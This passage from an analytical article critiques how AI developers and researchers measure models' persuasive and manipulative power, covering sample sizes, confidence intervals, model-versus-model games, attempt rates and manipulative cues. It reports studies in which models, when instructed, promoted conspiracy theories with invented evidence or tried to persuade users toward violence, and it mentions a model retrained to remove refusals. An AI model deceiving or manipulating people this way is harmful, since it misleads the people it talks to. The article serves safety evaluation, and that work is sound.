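Here p is the share making the target choice, averaged over the two arms, and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a 5-point difference when p is near 50%, n is 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 1,570.

| Difference between two models | People needed per arm |
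|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |

Of the 610 people in the Gemini 3 Pro study, 421 talked to an AI and 189 read the cards. The report gives these numbers "for each model", so it is unclear whether 421 people talked to each of the two models or were split between them. The study could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points between the models if 421 people talked to each, but the difference would have to be about 14 points if they were split evenly.

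The belief measures probably had even less power. In the later study by Akbulut and colleagues, each participant counted towards only one belief measure, either flipped or strengthened beliefs, depending on their initial opinion. If the safety study also split people this way, with about half in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 14 to 19 points.

Kowal and colleagues make a similar criticism. They point out that in Google's chart, Gemini 3 Pro's odds of flipping someone's belief were more than double those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with error bars that spanned almost the whole figure. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model is more effective and the study was too small to confirm it. The other belief measure rose too, which supports their view, especially if different participants contributed to each measure. But critics are more likely to notice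 the measures that rose most, and an estimate this noisy can double by chance, so the data are consistent with either a large increase or none.

A confidence interval would have shown how large a difference between the models the data still allowed. Suppose 50% of people change their minds after talking to the old model and 55% after talking to the new one, with 421 people in each arm. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 12. The increase is not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with the new model being 12 points more manipulative.

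To show that a new model is no worse, a developer can set in advance the largest increase it would tolerate, then check that the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 5 points and the two models are equally manipulative, this also takes about 1,570 people per arm for an 80% chance of success.

### A test without people

Some developers test one model on another to avoid the cost of human participants. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses OpenAI's game MakeMeSay, in which one model has to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns, without using the word or having the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games against Grok 3 Mini, a small model, while the earlier Grok 4 won 13%. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion because it did poorly on a particularly simple test.

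The win rate is a raw success rate, but both models played the same game, so it can rank them at that game. It is much weaker evidence of how they influence people, because a model can lose a word game against software and still be persuasive in an ordinary conversation. Grok 4, for example, had a 13% win rate but strongly increased people's belief in conspiracy theories in an experiment described below.

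Simulated users can also change how a model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones, and they suggest that the two kinds of participant interact with the model differently.

### Models that refuse

A model may score low because it argues badly or because it declines to argue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. In the last experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models and allowed the models to invent evidence.

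The attempt rate is the share of conversations in which a model told to manipulate tries to do so. Here a language model judged this from the AI's first substantive reply. The table covers the people whose AI had instructions to promote the theory. Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the change in the share of people who said they would probably share a post supporting the theory:

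| Model | Attempt rate | Change in belief (95% interval) | Would share a supporting post (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) | −20.8 |

Costello and colleagues didn't include a control group without persuasion because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. The changes in belief could therefore include some change that persuasion didn't cause, but random assignment makes the comparison between models fair. A rough calculation puts Claude's lead over Grok at −3 to 7 points, which could easily be chance, and its lead over Gemini at 1 to 13 points, which probably isn't.

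The ranking depends on the direction of the argument. When the models argued against the theories, Gemini lowered belief by 25.3 points and Claude by 17.1, so Gemini was the weakest of the three willing models at promoting conspiracy theories and the strongest at debunking them. (Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while the experiment was running, so "Gemini" here is a mixture of two versions.)

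GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations, and in 62.5% it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Its result in the table includes refusals, so it measures what happens when a propagandist gives these instructions to the ordinary version of GPT-5.2. It does not measure how persuasive the model would be if someone got round its safeguards. Google's framework covers that second case, because it defines its critical levels by what a model could do without safeguards.

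If a is the attempt rate, the two effects are related by

effect as deployed = a × (effect when it tries) + (1 − a) × (effect when it does not)

Dividing the effect as deployed by a gives the effect when the model tries only if a conversation without an attempt leaves people's beliefs unchanged. The method resembles dividing by the share of people exposed to find a complier effect. For GPT-5.2, dividing by a gives −14.0/0.214, or −65 points, which would mean that the model's efforts to promote conspiracy theories eliminated nearly all belief in them.

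In another experiment, the older model GPT-4o was instructed to promote the theory using only accurate arguments. It tried to do so in 85.2% of conversations, and belief rose by 4.55 points overall. Where it did not try, belief fell by 14.4 points, often because the model began presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Dividing the overall rise by the attempt rate gives an effect of 5.3 points when the model tries. The full formula, which also accounts for the fall when it does not try, gives (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4)/0.852, or about 7.8 points.

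When attempts are rare, the formula's result depends heavily on the model's effect in conversations where it did not try. If GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 18 points when it did not try, its effect when it did try would be about +1 point. If it lowered belief by 25 points, the result would be +26. Researchers can avoid this calculation by looking only at conversations in which the model tried, but those may not be typical, because a model might promote one theory and refuse to promote another, and some theories move people more. Across the four experiments, the gap between arguing for and arguing against was 38.7 points for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

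Costello and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they compared promoting with debunking. For each conversation in the first three experiments, they worked out whether the model would have followed the opposite instruction, and then compared only conversations in which it would have followed both. Researchers could compare models in the same way, because participants write their opening message before the AI replies. They could send every message to every model and compare the models only on messages that all of them would act on. The result would apply only to the topics of those messages, and few topics would remain if one model nearly always refused.

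Another option is to remove the refusals. Costello and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to refuse as little as possible. It raised belief by 13.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the standard version, a difference that chance could explain. Both versions tried to do so in 97% of conversations, so the standard safeguards had barely restricted the model. The same comparison could reveal much more about a model like GPT-5.2, if the retraining did not change how well the model argues.

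### How stable attempt rates are

Measuring how often models try to persuade requires no human participants, so researchers can study topics on which persuading real people would be unethical. Kowal and colleagues, several of them at FAR.AI, told models to persuade a user of clearly harmful ideas, such as committing violence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro tried in about 90%, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

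These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% to 25% when the researchers set it to reason for longer before answering. At the original setting, the rate fell to 75% when they removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which described the task as research. Outside testers working with Google sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. Both findings can be right because the testers used different prompts and a different definition of harm.

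An attempt rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt, topic and setting that was tested. All three companies have released newer models since these tests. A comparison of deployed models' effects also goes out of date whenever a developer changes its safeguards, even if the model's ability to persuade stays the same.

An attempt rate also doesn't measure how fully a model complies with an instruction to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made Gemini 3 Pro less engaging in their health experiments. A judge would still count a less engaging conversation of this kind as an attempt.

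### Manipulative cues and their effects

Counts of manipulative cues in transcripts are a poor basis for comparing how much models influence people. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. With either prompt, the model did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, flipping them and getting people to sign a petition, but none of these outcomes differed significantly between the two prompts.

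The margin of error on this difference is about 5 points, based on about 660 people per arm, as in the explicitly steered group for strengthened beliefs. The extra cues could therefore have had a modest effect in either direction. The prompt that asked for cues did, however, strengthen more beliefs in finance and flip more in health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say how far cues explain those gaps.

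In two comparisons, the model that used more manipulative cues or a higher share of false claims was not shown to be more effective. In Google DeepMind's safety tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. There was no evidence that this made it more effective, but the tests could have missed a sizeable difference. In the conspiracy experiment, 88.6% of Gemini's claims supporting conspiracy theories were false, compared with 40.7% of Claude's, but Claude increased belief in the theories more.

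Different manipulative cues may have opposite effects. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. But the cues were not randomly assigned. If the model used fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, those appeals would look counterproductive even if they made people more likely to change their beliefs. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning which cues the model may use.
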